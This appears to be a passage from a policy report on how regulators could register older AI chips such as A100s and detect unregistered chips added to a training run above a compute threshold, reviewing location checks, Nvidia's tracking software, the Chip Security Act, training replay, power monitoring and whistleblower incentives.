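Google and Meta also own so many chips that secretly adding unregistered ones would gain them nothing. The five firms rent out much of the rest of their capacity, and they know who their customers are. OpenAI, for example, used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and owned very little of that hardware.

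The other 29 percent is harder to trace. It amounted to nearly 6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, enough to perform 10^25 FLOP in about an hour and 10^26 in about half a day. Some of it belongs to well-known companies such as SpaceX, which has hundreds of thousands of H100-equivalents at single sites. The rest is spread among smaller cloud companies, universities and other owners around the world.

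A100s may be spread across more owners than newer chips, because the five largest firms' share was lower when A100s made up more of the total. If those firms owned 63 percent of the A100s sold in 2022 and 2023, about 330,000 belonged to others. This estimate is rough because Epoch AI's ownership data are weaker before 2023 and its published shares do not separate A100s from other chips.

According to Epoch AI, about 72 percent of the AI computing capacity sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. Even a complete American registry would miss more than a quarter of that capacity unless it also covered chips that American companies sold abroad.

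### Retirement, power and resale

Nobody knows exactly how long AI chips stay in service. Epoch AI puts the typical lifespan of an Nvidia data-centre chip at between three and six years. If A100s last three years, almost all of those sold in 2022 and 2023 would be gone by the end of 2026. If they last four and a half years, about 520,000 would remain, and if they last six, nearly all would. In *AI Chip Sales*, Epoch AI calls the lifespan controversial but considers it likely that many chips from 2023 or earlier are still in service.

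Epoch AI's older data series, which is broken down by chip generation, gives some idea of how quickly chips are retired. The total computing capacity of the A100's generation fell by about 8 percent between the second and fourth quarters of 2024, apparently because Epoch AI had begun to deduct retired chips. The previous generation, which includes the V100, lost about a quarter of its capacity during 2023 but was still equivalent to about 80,000 H100s at the end of 2024. Seven-year-old chips could therefore still add a meaningful amount of compute to a training run, although the V100's small memory and lack of bfloat16 support make it awkward to use.

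Electricity is too cheap to force most A100s out of use. An A100 draws up to 400 watts, and Epoch AI estimates that cooling, networking and other equipment roughly double that. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, running one costs about 8 cents an hour, while Cruz rented A100s for $1.25 an hour. Demand has also helped keep old chips valuable. The price of renting AI chips rose about 30 percent in the first months of 2026.

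A shortage of power is a stronger reason to replace A100s. At their rated power, A100s use about 1.8 times as much electricity per operation as H100s and 2.7 times as much as B200s. A data centre already using all the power it can get could do 2.7 times as much computation by replacing its A100s with B200s. The firms expanding fastest have the most to gain, so they may give up their A100s while the chips still work.

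Someone else can still use a chip after its first owner retires it. Rahman's price of $7,000 for an A100 is about half what Nvidia charged for a new one, and an owner is unlikely to scrap a working chip that could sell for thousands of dollars. Resale might make the regulator's task harder by moving chips from a few large firms with good records to many smaller owners. In 2024, reporters found 70 to 100 sellers in China's grey market, many of them handling only dozens of chips a month, though most of the chips in that market are newer.

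A regulator who counts old chips from sales figures will therefore overestimate how many still work, and will not know who has the working ones. For a single developer near the European threshold, not knowing who has them is the more serious problem. Even if nine-tenths of the A100s sold in 2022 and 2023 had already failed or been scrapped, about 90,000 would remain, more than 130 times the number in the worked example.

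## What chip tracking covers and how older chips could be brought in

Governments and chip makers are introducing ways to track AI chips, but mainly to stop smugglers from taking new ones to China. These tools do little to help a regulator find old A100s already in data centres. A list of serial numbers can include chips of any age. Location checks work on some chips already sold, but more ambitious tools, such as licences a chip needs to run, mostly require new hardware.

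### Four tools and the chips they work on

A serial-number registry doesn't require chips to have any special hardware features. Manufacturers already number their chips, so a regulator could register an A100 from 2021 as easily as a new chip, once its owner had declared it or an inspector had found it. But a serial number is easy to copy, and supplying one proves only that somebody knows it. Some newer chips can provide better proof, called attestation. Each holds a secret cryptographic key and uses it to sign a reply to the checker's software, which shows that a genuine chip is present.

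A location check by signal delay adds a clock. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply, and the server times the round trip. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so

greatest distance ≈ 200,000 km per second × round-trip time ÷ 2

If a chip responds to a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, it is at most about 500 kilometres away, so it cannot be in China, which is roughly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore. A slow response is much weaker evidence of location, because busy networks and indirect routes also cause delay.

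In *Location Verification for AI Chips*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, judged this the most promising approach. It found that a software-only version seems feasible and relatively cheap. The method is much less precise than GPS but harder to fool, and the institute recommended combining it with a central chip registry.

A location check can only test chips that the regulator already knows about. If a registered chip stops responding, the regulator has a reason to investigate, but no one notices when an unregistered chip doesn't respond because no one expected it to.

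Licences would go further by making a chip stop working, or slow down, unless its owner regularly obtained a new signed permission, valid for a set time or amount of computation. Ansari describes one design in which thousands of small security blocks, spread across the chip, each check the licence and can switch off circuits that the chip needs. Each block takes fewer than 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand blocks would use fewer than 400 million, or about 0.5 percent of the 80 billion on an H100.

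Nobody can add such circuits to a finished chip. The closest substitute on chips already sold is the H100's counters, which record operations, memory use and data traffic. A regulator could read these if the owner cooperates, but Ansari considers them the weakest option against an uncooperative owner because they were built for debugging and firmware can access them.

Ansari also cites estimates that chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop full on-chip controls, and that it would take another 4 years for enough chips to have them. If work began in January 2027, enough chips would have the controls sometime between mid-2032 and the start of 2035. Most A100s would have worn out by then, but unlicensed chips sold in the meantime would have replaced them as the older stock.

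The fourth tool would let each chip exchange data at high speed only with a fixed group of others, so that a buyer could not combine many small batches of chips into a large cluster. New chips could in principle block a fast connection to an A100 even if the A100 had no such feature, which would make it harder to synchronize old and new chips within one cluster.

A limit on fast links would do little against DiLoCo methods, because their learners exchange data over ordinary networks, which the limit would not affect. A limit strict enough to block that traffic would probably also prevent much of the chips' lawful use.

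| Tool | What it requires | Can it be added to chips already sold? | Does it measure computation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serial-number registry | a declaration or an inspection | yes, at any age | no |
| Location check by signal delay | software or firmware that can sign replies | to some newer chips | no |
| Licence to run | security circuits inside the chip | no, apart from reading existing counters | yes, if it meters operations |
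| Limit on communication | identity checks on the chip's fast links | only where firmware can enforce it | no |

### How well location checks work

*Tracking AI Chips*, a 2026 study by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares five kinds of location verification: physical inspections, inspections by mail, inspections by video, inventory software, and geolocation. Geolocation includes GPS, estimates based on the networks a chip connects to, and signal delay.

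Feldgoise told Tavenner that a good method has to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. The team judges that only physical inspections and signal delay meet all four criteria today. All the other methods fall short on security, and some also on verifiability or accuracy. The team recommends that the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces US export controls, begin by letting companies use any method that meets the criteria.

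The researchers compared the two methods that did pass, physical inspections and signal delay, by simulating more than 10 million scenarios and estimating what each would cost and how many diverted chips it would detect. Physical inspections did not detect more chips per dollar than signal delay in any scenario. This result is fairly robust to the numbers the team varied, though all the scenarios share the same underlying model. Feldgoise added that signal delay has serious limitations and that inspections remain useful for following up its leads.

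The ranking might be different for older chips, because an inspector can read an A100's serial number even if the chip has no software for answering a timed message. The study also counted diverted chips, meaning chips that had left their approved destination. Undeclared A100s that a developer uses for training in the country where they were sold do not meet that definition.

Chip tracking is limited partly by the accuracy of location checks, which CSET puts at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not to confirm that a chip is in the building where the registry places it, since a city may have dozens of data centres within 20 miles of one another.

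*Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, published by Tech Policy Press, argues that real-time tracking is not feasible at scale because chips sit inside servers that often belong to layered and opaque arrangements of companies. It adds that location means little without context, since an American firm might be using a chip in Singapore to host cloud services, while a middleman linked to China might be using the one beside it to train models.

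The feasibility objection is the weaker of the two. Checks do not have to be continuous to be useful, and Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes a range of methods that governments could introduce in about a year. Nvidia already estimates the locations of many thousands of chips. The objection about context is right, and it matters more for compute thresholds. A location record does not show what a chip is computing, for whom, or together with which other chips, so every registered chip in a run topped up with unregistered ones could pass its location check every day.

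### Nvidia's tracking software

Nvidia introduced its tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence, in 2025 and offers it free. Customers install a small program on their servers that reports the chips' health, integrity and inventory. The tool combines these reports with signal delays and other measurements to estimate where the equipment is, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

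Nvidia lists three chip generations that Fleet Intelligence supports: Hopper, which includes the H100 and H200, and the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Attestation is available only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin, so the tool's evidence about an H100 is weaker than its evidence about a Blackwell chip. The A100, from the generation before Hopper, is not on the list. Fleet Intelligence therefore works on millions of chips that Nvidia sold before the tool existed, but not on the ones most likely to be resold now.

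Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool was optional for customers until November 2026. Early that month, Bloomberg reported that computing providers in Southeast Asia would have to register with Fleet Intelligence to become official Nvidia Cloud Partners (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*). On 30 November, Nvidia extended the requirement to all "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mostly rent out AI chips) outside the United States. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, adds that Nvidia will keep visiting customers' sites after delivery to check that the products are still there.

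EconoTimes describes the wider requirement as already in force, Martin describes it as a plan, and Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia has given no start date. Just before the announcement, the Commerce Department had begun requiring licences for exports of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. CNA's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia* (2026) relayed a report that Nvidia had stopped deliveries to Southeast Asia.

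More than 100,000 chips use Fleet Intelligence so far. By Epoch AI's estimates, Nvidia had sold about 6.8 million Hopper and Blackwell chips by October 2025, so the tool covers perhaps 1.5 percent of the chips it supports. The new requirement will raise that share, but it will not apply to the big American cloud companies, which own most of the chips, or to a firm that buys used hardware and doesn't need Nvidia's approval.

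Nvidia can influence buyers because it controls the supply of new chips. Richard Rudometkin, an executive at the server company International Computer Concepts, told Martin that the new American rules are "another hurdle" for honest customers in Malaysia. He also said his company would gladly adopt Fleet Intelligence if that helped customers get approval to buy. Nvidia or a government could also cover older hardware by asking buyers to list every AI chip they already own before they receive new ones.

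### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require tracking for exported American chips. Members of the House of Representatives introduced it on 15 May 2025, and a committee approved it by 42 votes to 0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025). It has since become part of the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for a group of chip measures (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026).

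The Chip Security Act was not yet law on 9 December 2026. Negotiators had included it in the final text of the defence bill, which they released on 8 December. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) reports that the text was to go to the House Rules Committee the next day and then to both chambers for a final vote. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the bill was expected to pass within days with support from both parties.

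The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Representative Bill Huizenga offered in June, contains a full version of the Act. Negotiators may have changed the wording since. Huizenga's text covers chips and computers in certain export-control categories if their makers design or market them for data centres. Under the limits the Commerce Department set in October 2023, the main category starts at a score of 4,800. A chip's score is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The A100 scores 312 × 16 = 4,992, so it only just qualifies.

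The Act would require a "chip security mechanism" on covered products, but it defines the term broadly enough to include measures with no technology in them at all:

- regular audits or inventories at the user's approved site
- regular statements from an American company, or another that the Commerce Department trusts, that it still controls all its chips
- location checks by signal delay, using secure software or firmware
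- anything else that the department decides can show with significant confidence that the chips have not gone to a forbidden country

The department could not use the Act to justify demanding a remote off switch, a device that disables a chip outside a permitted area, or a location feature that needs hardware changes. This rules out compulsory licences of the kind Ansari describes. It also means companies could meet the requirement for older chips, since an audit works on any chip.

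The requirement applies to an older chip only when someone exports it, re-exports it from one foreign country to another, or transfers it within a foreign country, which in American export law means changing its user or use. An A100 that arrived in Malaysia in 2022 and stays with the same company for the same purpose would not be covered. If the company sold it to another company in Malaysia after the rule took effect, the requirement would apply. The Act would therefore cover some older chips abroad when they are resold, though its drafters had smuggling in mind.

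The department could also check the owner and location of any covered product that "has been exported", which seems to include earlier exports. It could keep a record of where each product is and who uses it, which would come close to a registry of American chips abroad. But keeping the record is optional, and the power to demand information for it applies to chips "being exported", so the entries for chips already abroad might contain little information. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) argues that the record should be compulsory, because inspectors could later use it to verify a treaty.

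None of these requirements applies to chips in the United States, which has about 72 percent of the AI computing capacity sold since 2022. American officials cannot carry out checks in China, which has about 10 percent. The Act would therefore cover the remaining 18 percent or so, minus the chips that stay with their current owners. It would not apply to a Californian developer who added A100s bought in Texas to a training run.

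The bill's timetable is slow by the industry's standards. If the President signed the bill at the end of December 2026, the Commerce Department would have until about July 2027 to report to Congress on suitable mechanisms, until September to propose rules, and until December to put them into force. It would have to study stronger mechanisms by the end of 2028 and could then take two more years to require them.

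Rehman notes that the original bill allowed 180 days instead of a year for the basic requirement, and assumes that industry pressure, mainly from the Semiconductor Industry Association, explains the change. The text also became weaker between March and June 2026. The committee's version required the department to make companies report when a mechanism failed to confirm a chip's location, while Huizenga's version provides only that the rule "may include" such a duty. After notifying Congress, the department could also waive any requirement that unduly burdened American competitiveness and harmed national security.

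The Bureau of Industry and Security would handle enforcement, and Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes its resources as extremely constrained. Automatic location checks would help the bureau decide where to send its few inspectors by flagging chips that might be in China, since the Act's purpose is to keep chips out of countries under an American arms embargo. The checks would not flag a chip that stays in Germany and contributes to an undeclared training run.

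### Asking owners to declare what they have

Registering older chips would need no new technology. A legislature could require everyone who holds more than a certain number of AI chips to declare each chip's type, serial number and location by a set date.

Most of the work of declaring chips would fall on the five companies that own most of the world's AI computing capacity, which must already keep inventories to run their data centres and bill their customers. The declarations that matter for a top-up would come from smaller owners. Some of them would not make any, since a developer planning to evade a threshold is unlikely to declare the chips it means to use.

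The duty would still be useful because it would create an offence that is simpler to prove. Today, a developer can legally keep 650 undeclared A100s in a second building, and a regulator who found them would have to reconstruct the whole training run to show that it exceeded 10^25 FLOP. If the law required registration, having undeclared chips would itself be a violation. Honest firms would also have a reason to refuse to rent or sell unregistered hardware.

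Exempting small groups of chips is sensible, since universities and small firms own many AI chips that pose no risk, but the limit has to apply to users as well as owners. If the law exempts groups of up to 16 H100-equivalents, as in the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues, thirteen owners could each hold 50 A100s without declaring them. A developer who rented from all thirteen would have the 650 chips in the worked example. Requiring owners to report who uses their chips for long periods would close this gap.

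### Rebuilding the record from sales

Manufacturers know which chips they made and who first bought them, so a regulator could use their sales records, as well as information from owners, to trace each chip from its first buyer onward. This would be easy for some products, such as Google's TPUs.

Nvidia's chips are harder to follow. Feldgoise told Tavenner that they may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before they reach a user. Each company should have a record of its own sale, but some of the companies will have closed, and a regulator would have to collect and match records from all of them, in several countries, for sales made up to six years ago.

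Sales records are most useful for checking declarations, because a regulator can look for chips that a manufacturer sold but nobody has declared. If owners eventually accounted for 95 percent of the 896,000 A100s sold in 2022 and 2023, about 45,000 would still be missing, nearly 70 times the number in the worked example. At 99 percent, about 9,000 would be missing. The regulator would have to account for more than 99.9 percent to leave fewer than 650 unexplained.

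No accounting of the world's chips will be complete enough to rule out a small top-up by itself. But a regulator usually has a particular developer in mind. If the records show that this developer, its landlord or a related company bought 1,000 A100s in 2022 and that only 200 appear in the declarations, the regulator can ask where the other 800 are. This needs accurate records for one firm and its suppliers, which is much more realistic than accurate records for everyone.

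### Resale and scrapping

Every sale of an older chip is a chance to add it to the registry. The law could require both the buyer and the seller to report the sale within a few days. If only the seller reported, a firm could claim to have sold chips it still had. Requiring both to report would also give each a reason to insist that the other be honest.

Such a duty would cover chips when they pass to smaller owners, but not chips that stay with their current owners. If it took effect in 2028, it would also miss most resales of the A100, given how long those chips are likely to last.

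Scrapping also needs a rule, because sales records don't distinguish scrapped chips from hidden ones. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues has inspectors certify scrapping, which is reasonable for a few hundred large sites. Sending inspectors every time a small company threw away a server would be expensive, so a national regulator might accept a certificate from an approved recycler and check a sample.

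### Amnesties and buy-backs

Some owners have a reason not to register their chips even if they have no interest in evading a threshold. They may hold smuggled chips, or chips they bought without asking where they came from, and registering them would mean admitting this. Under an amnesty, the government would promise not to punish past violations by anyone who registers before a deadline.

An amnesty would work only where the owner fears the government offering it. An American amnesty might persuade a cloud company in Singapore, but not a Chinese company that uses smuggled chips without objection from Beijing. An amnesty could also encourage more smuggling if buyers came to expect another. Setting a single short deadline and covering only chips bought before the announcement would reduce that risk.

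A buy-back would pay owners to give up old chips. At Rahman's price of $7,000 each, buying all 896,000 A100s would cost about $6.3 billion. Buying only the 330,000 or so that may belong to owners outside the five largest firms would cost $2.3 billion. An evader needs to keep 650 chips, worth about $4.6 million, and would not sell them. Most of the money would go to owners who were never going to break a rule, and the government would destroy useful hardware.

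Paying owners to register would be cheaper. A payment of 5 percent of the price comes to $350 per chip, or about $310 million for all the A100s. The regulator would learn where the cooperative owners' chips were, which would leave fewer to find. Spreading the payment over several years would also reward owners for keeping their details up to date.

### Gathering the chips at monitored sites

Scher and colleagues propose a treaty that would go beyond listing chips and gather those from larger clusters at declared sites that inspectors can monitor. This suits older chips unusually well because inspectors watch the building and its connections, so the chips need no special features. The treaty would make no exception for hardware that countries already own.

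The treaty's limit of 16 H100-equivalents equals 51 A100s by speed, but 16 of the 80-gigabyte A100s are enough to reach its memory limit. If exceeding either limit brings a cluster under the treaty, the memory limit is about three times as strict for these chips. A limit based only on speed allows more chips with each older generation, even though memory often determines whether old chips can help train a large model.

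Gathering chips is also by far the most intrusive of these measures. A country might accept it for its intended purpose, preventing a catastrophe, but is very unlikely to accept it to enforce a duty to notify the European Commission within two weeks.

### Registers that started late

Governments have previously registered dangerous goods that people already owned, with mixed results. Countries that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must declare the nuclear material they already hold, and the International Atomic Energy Agency checks the declaration. South Africa, which had secretly built several bombs, joined in 1991. Inspectors compared its declaration with years of operating records and found no sign that anything was missing. North Korea made its declaration in 1992, and chemical analysis of samples indicated that it had separated plutonium more often than it admitted.

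These cases suggest that inspectors can check a late declaration if the owner cooperates and the records survive, and that they can sometimes catch a false one. False declarations about chips would be much harder to catch, because making plutonium leaves physical traces that inspectors can date, while an A100 leaves nothing behind once someone removes it from a room.

Canada had less success with guns. A 1995 law required owners to register the rifles and shotguns they already had. The government had expected the firearms programme to cost taxpayers about C$2 million after fees, but by 2002 the Auditor General expected it to cost more than C$1 billion. In 2012, Parliament abolished registration for most rifles and shotguns.

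AI chips should be much easier to register than guns, because a handful of firms own most of them and they are of little use outside a powered and cooled data centre. The Canadian case is a better guide to a registry that tried to include every gaming chip that could conceivably help train a model. Such a registry would have to deal with millions of private owners, and its costs and the resentment it caused would be correspondingly high.

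### Whether to start with too many chips or too few

Advocates of a broad registry argue that it is easier to remove a chip later than to add one, because the registry's keeper can remove a chip with a single decision, while adding one requires finding it, possibly after several sales, and persuading its owner to cooperate. They conclude that a new registry should include a type of chip when in doubt and drop it if it proves harmless.

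The argument is sound for chips that are about to leave the factory or change hands, because recording them later will cost more. It is weaker for chips already in the inventories of Microsoft or Google, which will be about as easy to add next year as today. It also leaves out the cost to owners, which the Canadian case shows. These points favour registering new data-centre chips at once, adding older ones from A100s upwards whenever they are sold, rented or moved, and leaving out gaming chips unless there is evidence that developers are using them in large runs.

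Unless the legal thresholds have risen by then, removing old chips that still work from a registry would add to the unregistered chips a developer could use in a top-up. The registry's keeper would be tempted to remove old chips once the leading companies no longer train on them.

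## Finding unregistered chips that take part in a run

When only some of the chips in a run are unregistered, a regulator can start from the registered ones, which have a known owner, address and electricity supply. If the whole run were hidden, it would have nothing to examine until someone found a site. The finished model and its training records also reflect the work of every chip that took part, registered or not. Evidence from outside the registered site, such as power use, purchases and reports from staff, can also help, though most of it is more likely to reveal a large secret data centre than a few hundred old chips.

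### Comparing the declared model with the registered chips

The simplest check compares the two formulas for training compute. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, call this compute accounting. They work out how many hours of chip time a declared model can explain:

chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × utilisation)

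They then compare the result with the hours the chips ran. If the chips ran for much longer, this suggests that the owner also used them for something undeclared.

A top-up would instead leave the registered chip-hours short of what the model needed. In the worked example, 4,000 registered H100s ran for 70 days, or 6.7 million chip-hours. Suppose they and the 650 unregistered A100s trained a dense model with 100 billion parameters on 16.7 trillion tokens, which takes about 10^25 FLOP. At 40 percent utilisation, H100s alone would need 7.0 million chip-hours, about 300,000 more than the registered ones supplied.

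But a developer who declares 16.7 trillion tokens has already admitted to reaching the threshold. One who wants to hide it could declare 16 trillion, and the compute implied by the declared figures would then match the registered chips. The comparison therefore catches only developers whose figures contradict each other. A regulator who has the model can count its parameters, so the number of tokens most needs checking.

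The comparison also depends on the assumed utilisation. Baker and colleagues recommend a high estimate, which is strict when the regulator is looking for a surplus but lenient when it is looking for a shortfall. An error of two percentage points is again enough to hide the shortfall.

A regulator can measure utilisation by running part of the developer's program on similar hardware or by reading the H100's counters, but a short trial may not be accurate enough. Baker and colleagues note that the speed of Meta's Llama 3 training run varied by 1 to 2 percent with the time of day. Finding a 5 percent gap would take measurements from the whole run.

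### Replaying parts of the training record

To check the number of tokens, a regulator needs evidence that the training happened as the developer described it. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a way to get this evidence from the chips and the training record together.

At random times, each chip's firmware saves a copy of the part of the model in its memory. It also stores a hash, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the copy. The developer keeps a transcript of the run, containing the training text in order, the settings, and checkpoints, which are full copies of the model saved at intervals. Inspectors later choose chips at random, read their hashes and ask for the matching transcripts.

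To test a transcript, they repeat the training between a few pairs of neighbouring checkpoints. If W is the later checkpoint in the record and W′ is the one they get, they accept the segment when

‖W − W′‖ < ε

where ε allows for small random differences between repeated runs. Replaying a few segments costs far less than repeating the whole run. To protect trade secrets, the inspectors and the developer would do this on a cluster that both trust and that has no outside connection.

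Shavit also calculated how many chips to inspect. For a run that lasts a year, the formula reduces to

inspections per year = log(1 − p) ÷ log(1 − q)

where p is the desired chance of catching the run and q is the chance that a randomly chosen chip holds a copy from it. For a run of 10^25 FLOP hidden among the other work of 4,000 H100s, q is about 7.5 percent under Shavit's assumptions, so about 30 inspections would give a 90 percent chance of success.

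In a top-up, nearly all the registered chips would hold copies of the model, so a copy would be easy to find. But a copy saved before the run crosses the threshold only shows a model that is still below it, and if the run stops just past the threshold, there is almost no time to save a later copy. Shavit therefore guarantees detection only for runs that reach twice the threshold. A regulator that wants to catch smaller crossings has to set its detection target below the threshold.

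The method needs firmware that many older chips cannot run. Shavit warned that untracked chips already sold would set a lower limit on the size of run that inspectors could reliably detect. This limit matters less for a top-up than for a hidden run, because the registered chips hold copies of the same model.

### The trace of an undeclared learner

If the unregistered chips form a separate DiLoCo learner, replay might reveal their work directly. This is an inference from how the two methods work, and nobody appears to have tested it.

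A parameter in the shared model might start at 10.0. Two registered learners train separately and change it to 9.4 and 9.6, while an undeclared learner changes it to 8.9. If the system merges the three by simple averaging, the new value is 9.3. A regulator who replays the two registered learners' work gets 9.4 and 9.6, which average 9.5. The registered chips' work cannot explain the remaining change of 0.2.

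If the regulator suspects one missing learner of equal weight, it can calculate that learner's contribution as 3 × 9.3 − 9.4 − 9.6 = 8.9. Real systems use momentum and unequal weights, but the transcript would include these settings, so the regulator could allow for them. Mismatches across billions of parameters at every merge would need an explanation, even though a mismatch in one parameter might be an accident.

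If the old chips work in step with the new ones inside one cluster, replay cannot show which chips did the arithmetic. But it will reproduce the checkpoints only if the record includes the text that the old chips processed, so an accurate record gives the true number of tokens and therefore the total compute.

A small top-up would still be hard to detect this way. A learner that does 4 percent of the work will usually have little influence on each merge, and repeated training runs drift apart slightly even when everyone is honest. Baker and colleagues report that in some experiments this drift looked small compared with the signs of cheating, but those experiments did not involve top-ups. The developer could also submit a false record, and no replay method has yet been proven to catch every false record.

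*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, a later paper from 2023, adds a test based on the tendency of models to memorize recent training text especially well. An inspector can check whether each checkpoint has memorized the text listed just before it in the training record. The effect is stronger in larger models but seems to fade near the end of training. The test can check only declared text.

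The method also requires the developer to disclose its text, code and model to the verifier. It does not cover reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and produces its own training data. Reinforcement learning now takes up much more of leading developers' compute than it did in 2023, and the European count includes it.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rated the feasibility of partial replay as medium and put it one to five years away. In April 2026, Ansari still classed proof of training as needing research and development. *OVIG* (June 2026) is especially relevant to mixed runs because its method compares gradients and tolerates honest differences between hardware types. *OVIG* also notes that exact replay is hard in heavily optimised systems, and that cryptographic proofs of training still require too much computation for routine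 use on large models.

A regulator could not rely on replay today, but it could require developers to keep transcripts now and check them when the methods improve. A developer planning to falsify a record would then have to worry about future tests as well as present ones.

### Power, heat and satellite images

Electricity meters measure how much power a site draws, and infrared images show the heat it gives off. Satellite photographs can show new buildings and cooling equipment. According to Rahman, these methods make it impossible to hide a data centre big enough for the largest training runs. Kryś and colleagues put the power demand of such runs in 2025 at well above 100 megawatts, enough for about 80,000 households.

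The 650 A100s in the worked example would draw about half a megawatt, including cooling and other equipment, which is as much as about 400 households. If they are in a data centre built before the registry began, photographs would not show any new construction. A site with only 16 H100s would draw about 22 kilowatts, and Rahman considers sites of this size undetectable by their heat or power.

Power monitoring is more useful if the unregistered chips are in the registered building. At their rated power, the 4,000 H100s and their supporting equipment would draw about 5.6 megawatts. The A100s would add about 9 percent to that but only 4.5 percent to the computation, because older chips use more electricity per operation. A regulator who knows how much power the registered chips should draw might therefore detect the A100s more easily from the electricity bill than from the operation count.

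However, cooling needs vary with the weather, and chips rarely run at their rated power all the time. Baker and colleagues recommend measuring power at each server or chip to reduce these errors, but this works only where the regulator has installed a meter.

High power use also doesn't prove that chips are training AI. Climate models and other scientific programs can look similar, and Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring gives a false alarm. Detection programs that also use data on network traffic and chip activity have identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy on a set of known jobs, but nobody has systematically tested them on users who are trying to avoid detection.

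### Purchases, accounts and internet traffic

Financial investigators look for spending on chips, buildings, electricity and staff that a company cannot explain. Rahman thinks this method is a good way to find hidden runs because they cost so much. For example, secretly training a model on the scale of Llama 3.1-405B in small clusters would take about $441 million of hardware. A private company in a market economy could hardly spend that much without leaving records.

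A top-up is harder to spot because 650 A100s would cost only about $9 million. If the company bought them in 2022, there may be no recent purchase to find.

Old accounts could still help reveal unregistered chips, because companies normally list equipment as assets and reduce their recorded value each year. An auditor could compare that list with the chip registry. If 650 A100s appear in the accounts but not in the registry, the company has to explain where they went. Baker and colleagues treat financial audits as only a supplement to stronger checks, because a company can forge documents, but they add that forgery is riskier when staff can report it.

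Rahman rates internet traffic monitoring as very weak against both private developers and states.

### Staff who report

Rahman argues that whistleblowing becomes more effective as a run spreads over more sites, because more people have to buy, install and maintain the equipment. A simple model shows when this is right. If n people know about the violation and each independently has a chance r of reporting it, then

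chance of at least one report = 1 − (1 − r)^n

Suppose two people at each site know enough to report, and each has a 1 percent chance of doing so. Rahman's simulated run for 10^25 FLOP uses 34 sites, which gives a 50 percent chance of a report. The run for 10^26 uses 4,706 sites, so a report is almost certain. Topping up a registered run with unregistered chips at one extra site adds only two people, so the chance that one of them reports is 2 percent.

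These numbers are only illustrative, but they show that the argument depends on how many people understand what is happening. Someone who installs servers may not know what they are for or whether anyone has registered them. Adding sites helps detection much less if only a few managers know the whole plan.

On the other hand, engineers at the registered site would probably know about a top-up, because combining different types of chip takes careful planning. If 20 of them knew and each had the same 1 percent chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 18 percent. OpenAI listed 85 core contributors to GPT-4, according to Baker and colleagues. A top-up at a large, well-known company might therefore be riskier than a hidden run by a small and loyal team, even though it uses fewer sites. Baker and colleagues warn that reporting by insiders could become a weaker safeguard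 as AI takes over more engineering work.

They also suggest two ways to make reports more likely. Employees could be allowed to see the parts of their employer's declaration that cover their own work. A technician who looks after A100s would then notice if the declaration listed only H100s, even without knowing about the threshold. The regulator could also invite all relevant staff to private meetings of equal length, so that the employer could not tell who had made a report.

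Paying whistleblowers can also help. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, pays them 10 to 30 percent of the penalties that result from their information. If the EU paid the same share of a €15 million fine, an informant would receive between €1.5 million and €4.5 million. Paying only when investigators can confirm the report would discourage false accusations.

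The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would create a similar programme for violations of American chip export rules, with rewards and anonymous reporting to the Bureau of Industry and Security. Members of Congress introduced it in both chambers in 2025, and Rahman reports that the Senate had passed it by spring 2026. It also needs House approval and the President's signature to become law. The Act is not among the three chip export measures that news reports list in the final text of December's defence bill.

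If it becomes law, the Act would be more useful against smuggling than against top-ups. It could lead investigators to smuggled chips before anyone trains on them, but it would not reward someone for reporting A100s that a Californian company bought legally and left out of a registry. Rahman proposes a parallel programme for unauthorised training runs, which would cover that case if the run itself broke the law.

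### Inspections at short notice

Inspections work on chips of any age. Rahman recommends challenge inspections, which inspectors carry out at short notice when they suspect a violation. Nuclear arms control provides a precedent, as a treaty that took effect in 2011 allowed the United States and Russia to inspect each other's nuclear forces up to 18 times a year.

Inspectors would have a good chance of finding unregistered chips added to a run if the chips were in the registered building. At eight per server, 650 A100s fill more than 80 servers, which are hard to remove in a few hours while a run depends on them. Inspectors could also compare the building with its plans to look for undeclared rooms, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does at nuclear sites.

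If the chips are in another building, inspectors first need its address. They might get it from a lease, an electricity account, a former employee or the registered site's network connections. This need for an address is partly why Baker and colleagues call inspections for hidden clusters supplementary.

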